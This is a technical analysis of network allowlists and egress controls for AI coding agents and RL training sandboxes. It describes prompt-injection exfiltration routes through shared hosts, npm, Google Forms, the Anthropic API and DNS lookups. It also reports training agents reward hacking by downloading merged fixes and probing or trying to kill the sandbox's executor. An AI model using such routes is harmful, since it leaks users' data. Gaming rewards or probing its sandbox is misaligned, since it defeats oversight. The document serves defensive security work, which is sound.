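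Approval can come from a person or from OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second agent that can allow requests to cross the sandbox boundary if it rates the risk as low. If the reviewer crashes or returns an unreadable answer, Codex does not carry out the action. But when the reviewer works normally, access to an unfamiliar domain again depends partly on a model's judgement.

### Copilot's firewall

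Copilot cloud agent runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. GitHub turns on a firewall and a recommended allowlist by default. The firewall always permits the hosts Copilot uses to interact with GitHub, even if an administrator turns off the recommended allowlist.

The recommended list covers operating-system packages, container images, language packages, browser downloads and the certificate authorities that let programs check a site's identity. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, has about three times as many entries as Codex's common-dependencies list, but some of its entries are narrower. Codex's list includes all of azure.com, while GitHub's includes one host there and 22 storage accounts on Microsoft's cloud. For Google's public storage service, GitHub's list permits four named storage areas instead of the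 entire host.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, the page where developers review the proposed change. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can see that a test failed because a download was missing, or that the agent tried to contact a strange site. A leak through an allowed host produces no warning, because the firewall doesn't block it.

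According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It does not cover MCP servers or the steps that set up the agent's machine. A harmful package installed during setup can therefore contact any host, as it can in Codex's first phase, and an MCP server can send data to hosts that the agent's own commands cannot reach. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, and advises against treating it as a complete security solution.

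Custom entries in Copilot's allowlist can name a domain or a full web address. A domain entry also covers all its subdomains, while a web address allows only the given path and anything below it. In local Codex, `example.com` matches a single host, so an administrator who copies a list from Codex to Copilot can allow more hosts than intended.

GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced on 3 April that administrators could set the agent's firewall rules for all of an organisation's repositories. By default, each repository still decides whether to use the firewall and the recommended list. Custom entries from the organisation and the repository both apply, and a repository cannot remove entries it inherits. An organisation that wants a fixed list has to lock the firewall on and stop repositories from adding their own rules.

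### Broad lists and the need to install software

Researchers object to the common-dependencies list because some of its domains let outsiders run their own servers. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* showed that the azure.com entry let a manipulated agent connect to a server the researcher had rented on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. The company had warned users about the risks of internet access, but someone choosing a list called "Common dependencies" would hardly expect it to allow connections to rented servers.

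The entry was still there in May 2026. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* argues that attacks that researchers have demonstrated against the preset are still possible. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its claim fits OpenAI's published list.

A coding agent that cannot install packages may be unable to run a project at all. In a forum thread about pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, users reported that none of their projects worked or that every package download failed. At the time, Codex had no internet access after setup. OpenAI later made access configurable.

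Installing everything in advance is also difficult when the agent chooses the packages. In another forum post, *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, a user explains that Codex decides which Python packages a new feature needs. The user couldn't predict these choices, so they allowed all domains. Codex still reported blocked downloads and asked for access to pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org.

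The user in this example could have chosen a narrower list. They did not know which packages Codex would need, but Python packages normally come from the same two hosts. Allowing only those hosts would have covered most packages without allowing access to azure.com or the rest of the internet.

GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes how Agentic Workflows, a separate GitHub product for automated agent tasks, applies this idea. The default allows access to basic infrastructure and common package mirrors, and an operator can add groups of hosts for particular languages, such as Python or Node.js. OpenAI is stricter in the restricted mode of its hosted agent environments, where an operator lists between 1 and 100 exact host names. The list can't include wildcards, and if a site redirects downloads to another host, the operator must list both. This takes more work, and installations may fail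 until the list is complete.

The objection to broad presets is strongest for general domains such as azure.com, because most projects can install packages without them. It is weaker for package registries, although an attacker can also use an account on these shared hosts to receive data. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* lists npm, the main JavaScript registry, first among commonly allowed domains, with a caveat.

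An allowlist for the project's own languages is therefore a better starting point than Codex's preset when the agent has to choose packages as it works. If the lockfile already lists every package the project needs, Codex can install them during setup and then run the agent without network access.

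## Claude Code's default domains and the problem of shared hosts

Claude Code also runs in the cloud, where each session gets a new virtual machine with a copy of the repository. The machine's network access depends on its cloud environment, a configuration that is also the last of Claude Tag's three allow layers. The default allowlist is about as long as Copilot's and includes many shared hosts, where anyone can have an account. An agent that can reach one may be able to send data to a stranger's account there.

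### Network levels and the default list

Anthropic offers three levels of network access for an environment:

- None blocks all connections through the session's network.
- Limited allows the domains that the user lists, together with a default allowlist if the user ticks "Allow package managers".
- Full allows every domain.

A new environment starts at Limited with the box ticked. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described four levels, including Trusted for the default list and Custom for the user's own list. Anthropic has since merged these two into Limited. An old Custom list that contained a bare `*` now opens as Full, a more accurate label because such a list never restricted anything.

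The "Allow package managers" box allows access to more than package managers. In July the default list had 202 entries, and fewer than half were for programming-language package managers.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language package managers | 78 | registry.npmjs.org, pypi.org |
| Development tools | 29 | nodejs.org, releases.hashicorp.com |
| Cloud platforms | 27 | *.amazonaws.com, storage.googleapis.com, azure.com |
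| Code hosts | 18 | github.com, gist.github.com, gitlab.com |
| Container registries | 13 | registry-1.docker.io, ghcr.io |
| Monitoring services | 11 | *.datadoghq.com, sentry.io |
| Linux distributions | 9 | archive.ubuntu.com, *.nixos.org |
| Other | 17 | api.anthropic.com, *.sourceforge.net |

By November Anthropic had added `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, which covers customers' storage on Cloudflare's R2 service.

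If a session requests a host that the list does not cover, the request fails with status 403 and the reason "host_not_allowed". Anthropic warns that a scheduled task can finish with the status "Succeeded" even though a blocked request stopped it from doing its work. The blocked request appears only in the transcript.

As in Codex cloud, a setup script can install packages before the agent starts. However, Claude Code's script has the same network level as the agent, so installation fails when that level is None. No single setting lets the script download packages and then keeps the agent offline, which was the default in Codex cloud. The script can access fewer secrets than in Codex, because it runs before the session loads its environment variables and cannot use the keys that Anthropic's proxy adds to later requests.

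On Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner can create a shared environment with a short allowlist, but cannot apply it to the environments members create for themselves. Claude Tag channels use only organisation-level environments, so a member's personal settings do not affect them.

### Traffic that takes another path

Some traffic does not go through the allowlist, whichever level the user chooses. Anthropic's documentation identifies these routes:

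| Traffic | Route | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub operations | A separate GitHub proxy | For API requests, the repositories attached to the session |
| Connectors | Anthropic's servers | Which connectors the user has turned on |
| Requests to hosts with a network secret | The agent proxy, which adds the key | The hosts listed with the secret |
| Claude Code's own traffic to Anthropic | A connection to the Anthropic API | The None level leaves it open |

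Web search that runs on the provider's servers is outside the sandbox's allowlist as well.

The GitHub proxy keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine. Its repository limit also applies to source archive downloads, even from public repositories. Individual files from public repositories, however, come from raw.githubusercontent.com, which goes through the ordinary allowlist.

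In July the proxy also limited `git push` to the session's current branch. By November it no longer limited which branches a push could update, but it rejected branch deletions and tag pushes. Anthropic now advises customers to protect important branches with GitHub's own rules.

Connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so a user doesn't need to add the connector's host to the allowlist. A session with network access set to None can therefore still post to Slack if it has a Slack connector. Scheduled tasks include all of the user's connectors by default, and Claude can use them to write as well as read. Anthropic's separate service for managed agents is stricter. According to Anthropic's documentation, an operator using its limited mode has to set `allow_mcp_servers` to true before agents can reach connector hosts that aren't on the allowlist.

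A network secret is a key that a user stores in an environment together with the hosts that should receive it. As with Claude Tag's connectors, the proxy adds the key after the request leaves the virtual machine. Anthropic introduced this feature after July, when there was still no dedicated place for secrets, according to its documentation.

Storing a secret also allows network access to the secret's host. If an environment's network access is set to None and a user adds a secret for api.example.com, every session in that environment can reach api.example.com, no matter who starts the session. The secret stays active until someone deletes it. It can also cover a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, although Team and Enterprise members without an administrator role can enter only one exact host. Anyone reviewing an environment's egress therefore has to check its secrets as well as its allowed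 domains.

The proxy never adds a network secret to requests to GitHub, api.anthropic.com or several public package registries, including npm and PyPI. Storing a secret for one of these hosts also does not allow traffic to that host.

### Why a permitted domain is not a permitted recipient

An allowlist specifies which hosts a sandbox can reach, but not which account on a cloud service receives the data. This may matter little for a company's own website, where the company controls everything behind the domain, but a storage service can serve millions of unrelated customers from one domain.

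Consider a team that keeps build files in a bucket, a named storage area on Amazon's S3 service. The bucket's host name is `team-builds.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, where `us-east-1` is the Amazon region. A stranger can open an Amazon account and create buckets with names of the same form. The team could allow its own bucket with any of three entries:

| Allowlist entry | Team's bucket | Stranger's bucket in the same region | Stranger's bucket in another region |
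|---|---|---|---|
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |
| `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` | Reachable | Reachable | Blocked |
| `team-builds.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` | Reachable | Blocked | Blocked |

The first entry is on the default list. It covers far more than storage, because Amazon also gives names under this domain to servers it rents to customers.

Amazon's access checks do not solve the problem, because they protect a bucket's owner from unauthorised users. If a hidden instruction supplies a key to the stranger's own bucket, Amazon accepts the upload because the bucket's owner has authorised it. Removing the team's own credentials from the sandbox does not help either, since the upload does not use them.

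In its documentation for Claude Desktop, the Claude app that runs on the user's computer, Anthropic warns that if an administrator allows a host that many organisations share, the agent's shell can reach it "with any account's credentials" and send data to an account outside the organisation. In Cowork and Chat, Desktop's Web Fetch tool is more limited than the shell because the model can choose only the address of a page and cannot add credentials, headers or a request body.

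Cursor has the same problem with its own storage. Its cloud agents upload screenshots, videos and log references to a single S3 bucket, and customers with a restricted network must allow that bucket's host. Cursor tells them to allow the exact hostname rather than `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, which would let a manipulated agent reach every bucket in the region. If a customer blocks the host, the uploads stop but the agent otherwise keeps working.

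Other vendors' presets are broad too. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has an access level called "Common dependencies" that includes amazonaws.com, according to its *Internet Access* documentation. OpenAI's preset has the same name.

An exact host name can pose the same problem as a wildcard, because many customers can share it. PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free npm account can publish a package, so a manipulated agent could publish private data in a package that the attacker can read. An agent could also leak data through GitHub's public repositories and gists (short shared files), although Claude Code's GitHub proxy blocks API requests for repositories outside the session.

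Restricting HTTP methods does not always stop data from leaving the sandbox. PromptArmor notes that docs.google.com hosts forms that accept answers through the URL, so a GET request can send data to the form's owner.

The model provider's own API can also be a shared host. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported that a hidden instruction could make Claude upload files from its code sandbox to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox's default settings allowed api.anthropic.com, and the API accepted the files because the request carried the attacker's key. Anthropic first closed the report as out of scope, but later acknowledged that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed it.

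The sandbox in that case belonged to Claude's chat product. Claude Code's default list still contained api.anthropic.com in November 2026, but this alone does not show that the same upload would work in Claude Code, since Anthropic could block it at the proxy or at the API. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that even with network access turned off, Claude Code can still communicate with the Anthropic API, which may allow data to leave the virtual machine.

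Administrators of Claude Desktop must now add api.anthropic.com to the allowlist themselves if shell commands need it. Earlier versions added some such hosts automatically.

### Coding agents behind a 205-domain list

The usual argument for a broad default list is that agents need it to do their work. Boundary-Bench offers some evidence on this, because its strictest policy uses an allowlist that Davidovich and colleagues adapted from Claude Code's. The adapted list has 205 domains, including `*.amazonaws.com`, gist.github.com and api.anthropic.com. The researchers ran each agent under three policies: no restrictions, no administrator rights, and all restrictions, including the allowlist.

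On the 82 tasks that remained possible under all restrictions, the twelve models had these success rates:

| Model | No restrictions | Ordinary user only | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% | 61.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
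| Claude Fable 5 | 77.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1% | 64.6% | 58.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.2% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 55.7% | 48.8% | 43.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 58.9% | 50.4% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 78.0% | 79.3% |

Each model used a particular agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex, so the differences between rows are not due to the models alone. With three attempts per task, small differences may also be due to chance. Four models did slightly better with all restrictions than when the only restriction was running as an ordinary user, which is hard to explain as an effect of the policy.

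Davidovich and colleagues give average success rates of 72.5%, 66.9% and 65.1% for the three conditions. (The last two are slightly higher than the averages of the table's columns, apparently because they include some valid solutions that the original automatic checks had rejected.) Removing administrator rights therefore lowered the average success rate by 5.6 percentage points, and all the remaining restrictions together lowered it by another 1.8. The allowlist accounts for an unknown share of the 1.8 points.

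The benchmark's own solutions to 36 tasks needed internet access and used 30 domains in all, nine of which were on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues left the other 21 blocked because adding them would have tailored the allowlist to the benchmark.

Only one task became impossible because of the network rule alone. It required a particular file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and no allowed host had a copy. In six more tasks, the network rule alone broke the benchmark's own solution, but the researchers found another solution. In eleven others, the network rule and the limits on files or privileges together broke the benchmark's solution. Fifteen more solutions failed only because of the file or privilege limits.

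Two of the replacement solutions depended on `*.amazonaws.com`. One fetched a Hugging Face model from an older storage location on Amazon's servers, and the other fetched protein structures from an archive there. The broad entry helped here by giving access to useful files that nobody had thought to list. But it would also let a manipulated agent reach a stranger's bucket, and an operator could have supported both tasks by adding the exact hosts.

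Boundary-Bench also counted blocked actions, which are operations the policy denied. Nobody told the agents what the policy was, so a blocked action does not mean that an agent disobeyed. Of the 3,204 runs with all restrictions, 2,051 had complete records, and 675 of those had at least one blocked action. Network denials made up 5,250 of the 5,800 blocked actions.

That share exaggerates how often agents ran into the network rules. Runs with at least one network denial averaged 10.5 of them, while runs with at least one privilege denial averaged 1.4. The researchers estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeated attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same run. Some of the repeats probably came from package installers, which retry automatically. The gap is smaller when counted by run, since 500 runs had a network denial and 283 had a privilege denial.

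When an agent could not use its first approach, it usually looked for another. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a tool from source. Across the 82 tasks, most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and few came from the agent giving up early. An operator can therefore reduce both costs and failed runs by allowing the right package hosts in advance.

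The study measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, and it shows that agents can complete most of these tasks behind a list of this kind. It did not include attacks on the agents, so it does not show whether the list would keep data from leaving the sandbox.

### Narrowing access to a shared host

Listing exact hosts works well for S3 buckets, because each bucket can have its own host name. In Claude Code's cloud environments, this means clearing "Allow package managers" and entering the required hosts, since the default list includes the wildcard for Amazon. A Python project might need only pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org and the host name of its own bucket. GitHub operations would still work through their separate proxy.

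The operator has to check that the exact host belongs to only one customer. Amazon also accepts requests at `s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, with the bucket's name in the path instead of the host name. An allowlist entry for that host contains no wildcard but still covers every customer's buckets in the region. Google's `storage.googleapis.com` works similarly and is on Claude Code's default list.

Path rules can separate customers who share a host name. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* argues that domain rules are often too coarse and that a proxy must inspect the content of traffic. Formal sells products for controlling such access, but the examples above support its point. GitHub's firewall for Copilot allows four named areas of Google's storage service, and Claude Code's GitHub proxy limits API requests by repository. A proxy could also let an agent download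 npm packages while blocking requests to publish them.

Path rules require the proxy to decrypt TLS, and whoever writes them must understand the service's API. They also fail when the path does not identify the recipient. GitHub's GraphQL interface receives all queries at one address, and Anthropic's proxy rejects them, which also blocks some common commands of GitHub's command-line tool. On api.anthropic.com, the key in the request determines whose account receives an uploaded file, so a path rule could block all uploads but not just those to a stranger's account. The "Allowed domains" field in Claude Code's environments takes domains, so a customer who wants path rules needs another proxy.

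An organisation can run a private mirror, which is its own package server, and let the agent reach that server but not npm or PyPI. If agents have read-only access, they cannot publish packages through the mirror. Any data an agent puts in a request also goes first to the organisation's own machine. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand may pass the requested name to the public registry, so the strictest version holds only packages that somebody has already approved.

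Mirrors take work to maintain, and they do not make a harmful package safe. They can also be hard to reach from a provider's cloud. Cursor offers Enterprise customers private connections to package registries. Anthropic says that a service that uses a network secret must accept connections from the internet, so customers who want to keep a mirror private may need to run Claude Code sessions on their own infrastructure.

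Credentials tied to one account protect that account, but they do not necessarily keep data inside it. Cursor recommends short-lived identity tokens instead of permanent keys for cloud services. A stolen token soon stops working, which limits what a thief can do with the organisation's account. But short-lived tokens do not stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's account with a key the attacker supplies.

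To close that route, the proxy has to reject any credential that the sandbox supplies, or replace it with the organisation's own so that every request uses the organisation's account. Replacing the credential is not enough for S3, because a stranger can allow other accounts to write to their bucket, and a request carrying the organisation's key could then deliver the data there. For storage, the operator needs to specify an exact host as well as a fixed credential.

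When all of a service's customers use the same host and path, an egress policy has to rely more on the credential to tell them apart. This is easier for a model provider with its own API, because it runs both the sandbox and the service that receives the request. It can check which customer started the session and refuse an upload that carries another customer's key.

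## Network rules in the training sandboxes of Avalon-M1, Beam and Sandman

Developers also use sandboxes to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. For a coding task, the sandbox usually holds a software project with a known bug, and the grader runs tests the agent has not seen.

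General Reasoning built its network rules while training Avalon-M1-Mini, a model whose agents work in teams. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the rules in the training sandboxes for Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox service that Amazon runs for its own training jobs.

### Overloaded services and downloaded answers

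Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026, and 11,858 existed at once during a later expansion. Reflection's training produced more than 100 million attempts in about four weeks, with sandboxes spread over more than 20 clusters. Attempts also arrive in bursts, and one Amazon run started 64 within a second. If each attempt installs packages from a public registry, the registry receives all those requests together. Reflection gives request volume as one reason for restricting access.

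The agent may also download the answer to its task. Many coding tasks come from public repositories whose developers have already fixed the bug, so the correct patch is on GitHub. General Reasoning first removed later commits from the copies in its sandboxes. According to *Avalon-M1*, an audit then found that 24 of 66 sessions on the OpenSWE task collection had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, while the rest scored 0.05. In another collection, SWE-rebench V2, network downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

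With a gap that large, the model learns in training to look for the patch instead of fixing the bug. It may also start to misbehave in other ways. General Reasoning cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to other misbehavior, including sabotage.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports similar figures from a Cursor audit in which a model reviewed 731 records of agents at work. The model attributed 57% of the reward hacks (ways of scoring without doing the task) to finding the merged fix on the public web, and 9% to searching the project's stored history. On the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, 63% of one frontier model's successes came from retrieving the fix. These percentages depend on the reviewing model's judgement, but they are consistent with General Reasoning's finding that downloaded fixes are common.

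The rules in earlier sections mostly stop private data from leaving the sandbox. A training sandbox also has to stop the agent from downloading the answer to its task. Codex's limit on HTTP methods would not prevent this, because downloading a patch takes only a GET request.

Blocking all network access can also distort scores. Yan and colleagues graded 500 known-correct patches from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified under various conditions, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound access. If a correct patch fails for that reason, the model is trained as if the patch were wrong. Before a run, Amazon therefore uses the job's own settings to check that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails.

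### Avalon-M1's ordered rules

Avalon-M1's agents have a root shell, so General Reasoning assumes they can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox and keeps the egress rules outside it, in a proxy and a Kubernetes network policy. The precaution seems justified, because agents in 25 of the training environments probed the platform itself, for example by trying to kill or trace the program that executes their commands. These attempts ended the agents' own sessions.

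Each sandbox has its own policy, which the proxy applies in this order:

1. Specific allow and deny rules, which can match a host, a path and an HTTP method.
2. Named presets for common sources, such as PyPI, npm, Ubuntu packages, Go modules and Rust crates.
3. A default deny for everything else.

The rules are ordered, which implies that the first matching rule decides. In Docker's sandboxes and local Codex, however, a deny rule wins regardless of its position. An ordered list can express narrow exceptions to both allow and deny rules, but a broad allow rule placed too early can override the deny rules below it.

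The proxy decrypts TLS so that it can apply the path and method rules. When it refuses a request, it returns status 403 with the reason, so the program fails at once instead of hanging.

A policy can also run in audit mode, in which the proxy logs the requests it would deny but lets them through. An operator can use the log to find a package host missing from the allowlist before the policy breaks any tasks. Audit mode gives no protection, so an agent can still download the fix.

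### Changing the policy between phases

Setting up a task often requires more network access than solving it, because setup has to clone repositories and install dependencies. Codex cloud originally handled this by taking the agent offline after setup. General Reasoning instead replaces the setup policy with a narrower one before the agent's first command.

The program that manages the task requests the change and waits for the proxy to confirm it. By the time the confirmation arrives, the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old one, including tunnels still waiting for an answer from an outside server.

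A setup script might start a large download from GitHub and leave it running in the background. If the proxy applied the new policy only to new requests, the download could finish after the agent had started work, and the agent could read the file. Closing the connection prevents this, but files that arrived earlier remain, so the setup still has to remove anything that contains the solution.

### A package registry that also holds the fix

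A preset that allows a package registry can restore access to code that a block on GitHub cuts off. The public module proxy for the Go programming language serves code packages, including unreleased code under a "pseudo-version", a version name that identifies a particular commit. For a task based on a Go project, the proxy therefore offers every later commit of that project, including the fix. Forks, which are copies of the repository under other owners, carry the same version tags and may also contain the fix.

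Take an invented project, `github.com/acme/parser`, with one fork at `github.com/rivera/parser`. The agent needs other Go packages to build and test the project. A policy in the style of Avalon-M1 would look like this:

| Order | Rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny the module path `github.com/acme/parser` | Blocks all versions of the project from the module proxy |
| 2 | Deny the module path `github.com/rivera/parser` | Blocks the fork |
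| 3 | Allow the Go preset | Permits the other packages |
| 4 | Deny everything else | Blocks GitHub's own site |

A request for an unrelated package matches neither of the first two rules, and the third allows it. A request for a later commit of `acme/parser` goes to the same host, but the first rule blocks it. If the preset came first, it would allow both requests. An allowlist of host names could not distinguish between them, whatever the order of its rules.

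The policy would miss any fork that isn't on its list, as well as any copy of the corrected code inside an unrelated package. General Reasoning therefore tailors its policies to the task as well as the host. For example, its machine-learning environments can download models from Hugging Face but not datasets.

### The path of a packet in Beam

Reflection keeps network control separate from sandbox isolation. Its sandboxes first ran only under gVisor, which handles a program's system calls itself instead of passing them directly to the host's operating system. Some tasks did not work properly under gVisor, so Reflection moved those tasks to small virtual machines. Both kinds of sandbox use the same network component.

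An outbound packet takes this route:

1. A program in the sandbox sends the packet in the ordinary way.
2. A component dedicated to that sandbox receives it. This component contains gVisor's userspace network stack, the code that assembles packets into connections, running as a normal program rather than in the operating system's kernel.
3. The component checks the destination, the protocol and the related DNS lookup against the policy. Where necessary, it also checks the site's TLS identity.
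4. If the policy forbids the connection, the component drops or rejects it. A dropped connection eventually times out, whereas a rejected one fails immediately.
5. If the policy allows the connection, the component creates new outbound traffic for it and sends this through an HTTP CONNECT tunnel. The tunnel carries the sandbox's identity and information about its policy.
6. An egress service shared by the whole cluster receives the tunnel. It answers from its cache, or routes the request to an internal mirror or an outside site, and logs it under the sandbox's identity.

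The sandbox's own packets never reach the internet, because the component sends out only traffic it creates itself. Programs also don't need to be configured to use a proxy, so the component checks packets even from programs that ignore proxy settings.

The cache and the mirrors reduce the load on outside services. In a typical Amazon run, the model tries each task eight times from the same image, and all eight attempts may well install the same package. With a cache, one download from the registry can supply them all. Reflection can also direct a registry request to a selected snapshot, a copy of the registry from a particular date. A snapshot from before the bug was fixed would not contain the fix, so nobody would have to list the forks. Reflection does not report choosing snapshots for this purpose, and an old snapshot may lack a package the task needs.

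Sharing one egress service normally makes it hard to tell which sandbox sent a request. If an outside site complained about heavy traffic, Reflection might otherwise know only the time and the service's address. The identity in the tunnel lets Reflection look up the sandbox in the log. The outside site still cannot identify the sandbox, because the tunnel ends at Reflection's service.

Reflection does not list what the log records about each request. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a more detailed design, in which the egress proxy signs a record of every attempt before responding. The record contains the method, host, port, path and decision, and the names of any known secrets in the request. For the body, query and headers, it keeps only sizes and hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. A grader can read these records when it sets the reward, so an attempt to fetch the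 answer could lower the reward.

Beam's web-search tasks use a third-party search provider, for which Reflection keeps separate blocklists. One lists known addresses of pages that publish the answers, and the other detects pages that contain both the question and its answer.

### The cost of intercepting TLS

Both Avalon-M1's path rules and a cache for encrypted downloads require a proxy that decrypts TLS. Reflection had to do separate work to make different kinds of program accept such a proxy's certificate.

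Reflection installed its certificate authority in the system's trust store, the list of authorities that programs rely on. Some language runtimes keep their own lists, so Reflection added the authority there as well and configured the common package managers to use it. Applications that use other stores need further changes. Reflection could not make interception work for programs with strict certificate pinning, which accept only a certificate or key that their developers chose in advance.

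In training, an agent might choose a suitable tool but score zero because the tool rejects the proxy's certificate. General Reasoning warns that training treats such a false zero like any other result. False zeros also tend to follow particular behaviour, so they can teach the model to avoid a tool that would work elsewhere.

Reflection describes these compatibility problems but does not report how many tasks they affected, or how much delay and computing time decryption adds. Filtering by host name avoids these problems, but it cannot distinguish a project's fix from the project's dependencies when both are on the same registry.

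### Six Sandman pods without their guard

Sandman's outbound guard is simpler. It blocks all traffic from a Kubernetes pod except traffic within the pod and replies to connections that others open. It also blocks the cloud metadata address. A short-lived container installs the rules before the agent's container starts, and the agent's container lacks the privilege to change them.

Yan and colleagues found that this guard was sometimes missing. They ran the usual check of reference patches and empty patches in six pods labelled as having no outbound access, and all six reached the internet. The label recorded the intended network setting but did not enforce it. Amazon had added the code that installs the guard to one patched version of the provider, the software that creates the pods, and the check used a version without it.

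The guard was designed to block traffic if something went wrong, but the system failed open in pods where the guard was not installed. The provider now applies the label only after installing the guard. Tests of direct connections and DNS lookups confirmed the fix.

The damage appears to have been limited, because the six pods belonged to the check rather than to a training run, and all 2,540 other pods with the label had the guard. However, two of Amazon's four earlier training campaigns, with 48 runs between them, had used no outbound guard.

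Amazon now also runs a probe inside each grading pod that compares the pod's actual network access with the declared setting. The probe would catch a missing guard even if the label were wrong. Yan and colleagues tested it with deliberately false declarations on 240 pods, and it refused every one. Those declarations concerned a time limit and a random seed, so the test did not cover false network settings.

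A second failure involved inbound traffic. Earlier versions of Sandman did not authenticate callers, and in a live test an unrelated pod ran commands inside sandboxes that had the outbound guard. Such a caller could alter a grading pod's files and change the reward. Since the outbound guard permits replies, the caller could presumably also read data from the sandbox. Sandman now requires a separate access token for each sandbox, and an inbound guard admits only the training job's pods and the machine that hosts the sandbox.

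### What the guards add to creation time

To measure how much the guards slow sandbox creation, one client repeatedly created a sandbox, ran one command and deleted the sandbox, for 300 seconds. Each sandbox had one virtual processor and 2 GiB of memory. The median creation time rose from 2.18 seconds without guards to 3.71 seconds with both the inbound and outbound guards on, an increase of 1.53 seconds, or 70%. The comparison did not test the guards separately, so the delay from the egress rule alone is unknown.

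Amazon also tested bursts of 10,000 requests from 16 client processes, with smaller sandboxes and cached images. With both guards, half the sandboxes were usable after 154 seconds and all after 315 seconds. In three runs without guards, half were usable after 100–104 seconds and all after 237–282 seconds. Only one run had both guards, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The delay probably matters little to training. In the runs that Yan and colleagues traced, waiting for an agent's sandbox took at most 0.9% of training step time. Waiting for a new grading sandbox took 4.5% to 6.8%, so a saving there would be more noticeable.

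### What each design can enforce

| | Avalon-M1 | Beam | Sandman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule applies | Proxy and Kubernetes policy outside the sandbox | A network component for each sandbox | Packet filter in the pod's own network |
| What it can tell apart | Hosts, paths and methods | Destinations, protocols, DNS names and TLS identities | Outgoing connections and replies |
| Package downloads | Through presets, with exceptions for the task's own code | Through mirrors, snapshots or allowed sites | None with the outbound guard |
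| Change of policy during a task | Yes, with old connections closed | Not described | Not described |
| Evidence about the network rules | Counts of downloaded fixes before the rules | None | Live checks and creation times |

Sandman's rule is the easiest to verify, because any successful outside connection proves it is missing. It suits tasks whose images already contain everything they need. Its weakness is that the agent runs as root in a container that shares its kernel with other pods, and an agent that broke out could escape the packet filter too. Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine.

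Other training systems also put their network rules where the agent cannot edit them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) uses a privileged container alongside the agent's. *Arctic-SWE* relies on the cluster's network layer because a model could remove the proxy settings.

Tasks that install packages need rules closer to those of Avalon-M1 or Beam. Avalon-M1's path rules deal most directly with a registry that holds the answer, while Beam's design better protects outside services and provides a log for each sandbox. Neither report measures how well its rules work. DeepSeek's platform sets a network policy for each task, but *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) does not evaluate those policies either.

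General Reasoning could fill part of this gap in the evidence by repeating its OpenSWE audit with the new policies on. A fall from 24 downloads to almost none would suggest that the rules work, provided that the audit also checked for other ways of getting the fixes. That check matters because agents turned to the network after the company removed the fixes from the repositories' history.

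## When a deny rule did not hold in AWS AgentCore and Claude Code

Amazon's six Sandman pods could reach the internet although they were labeled as offline. Customers of two commercial products had a similar problem when the setting they chose to block outside traffic could still let some out. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, had one such flaw, and Claude Code's local sandbox had two. AWS and Anthropic have since fixed all three.

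### Name lookups in AgentCore's Sandbox mode

AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code that an agent writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Each session gets a small virtual machine. The customer chooses one of three network modes: Public, VPC or Sandbox. Public mode has open internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's private network on AWS (a virtual private cloud). AWS originally described Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

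Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections but still answered DNS lookups for any public name. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), code in the sandbox could use these lookups to send data out and receive commands.

A DNS lookup can carry data because the DNS server that receives it usually passes the query to a server run by the domain's owner, who sees the full name and chooses the answer. Code in the sandbox can therefore exchange information with the owner through AWS's own DNS service, without opening a connection to any outside machine.

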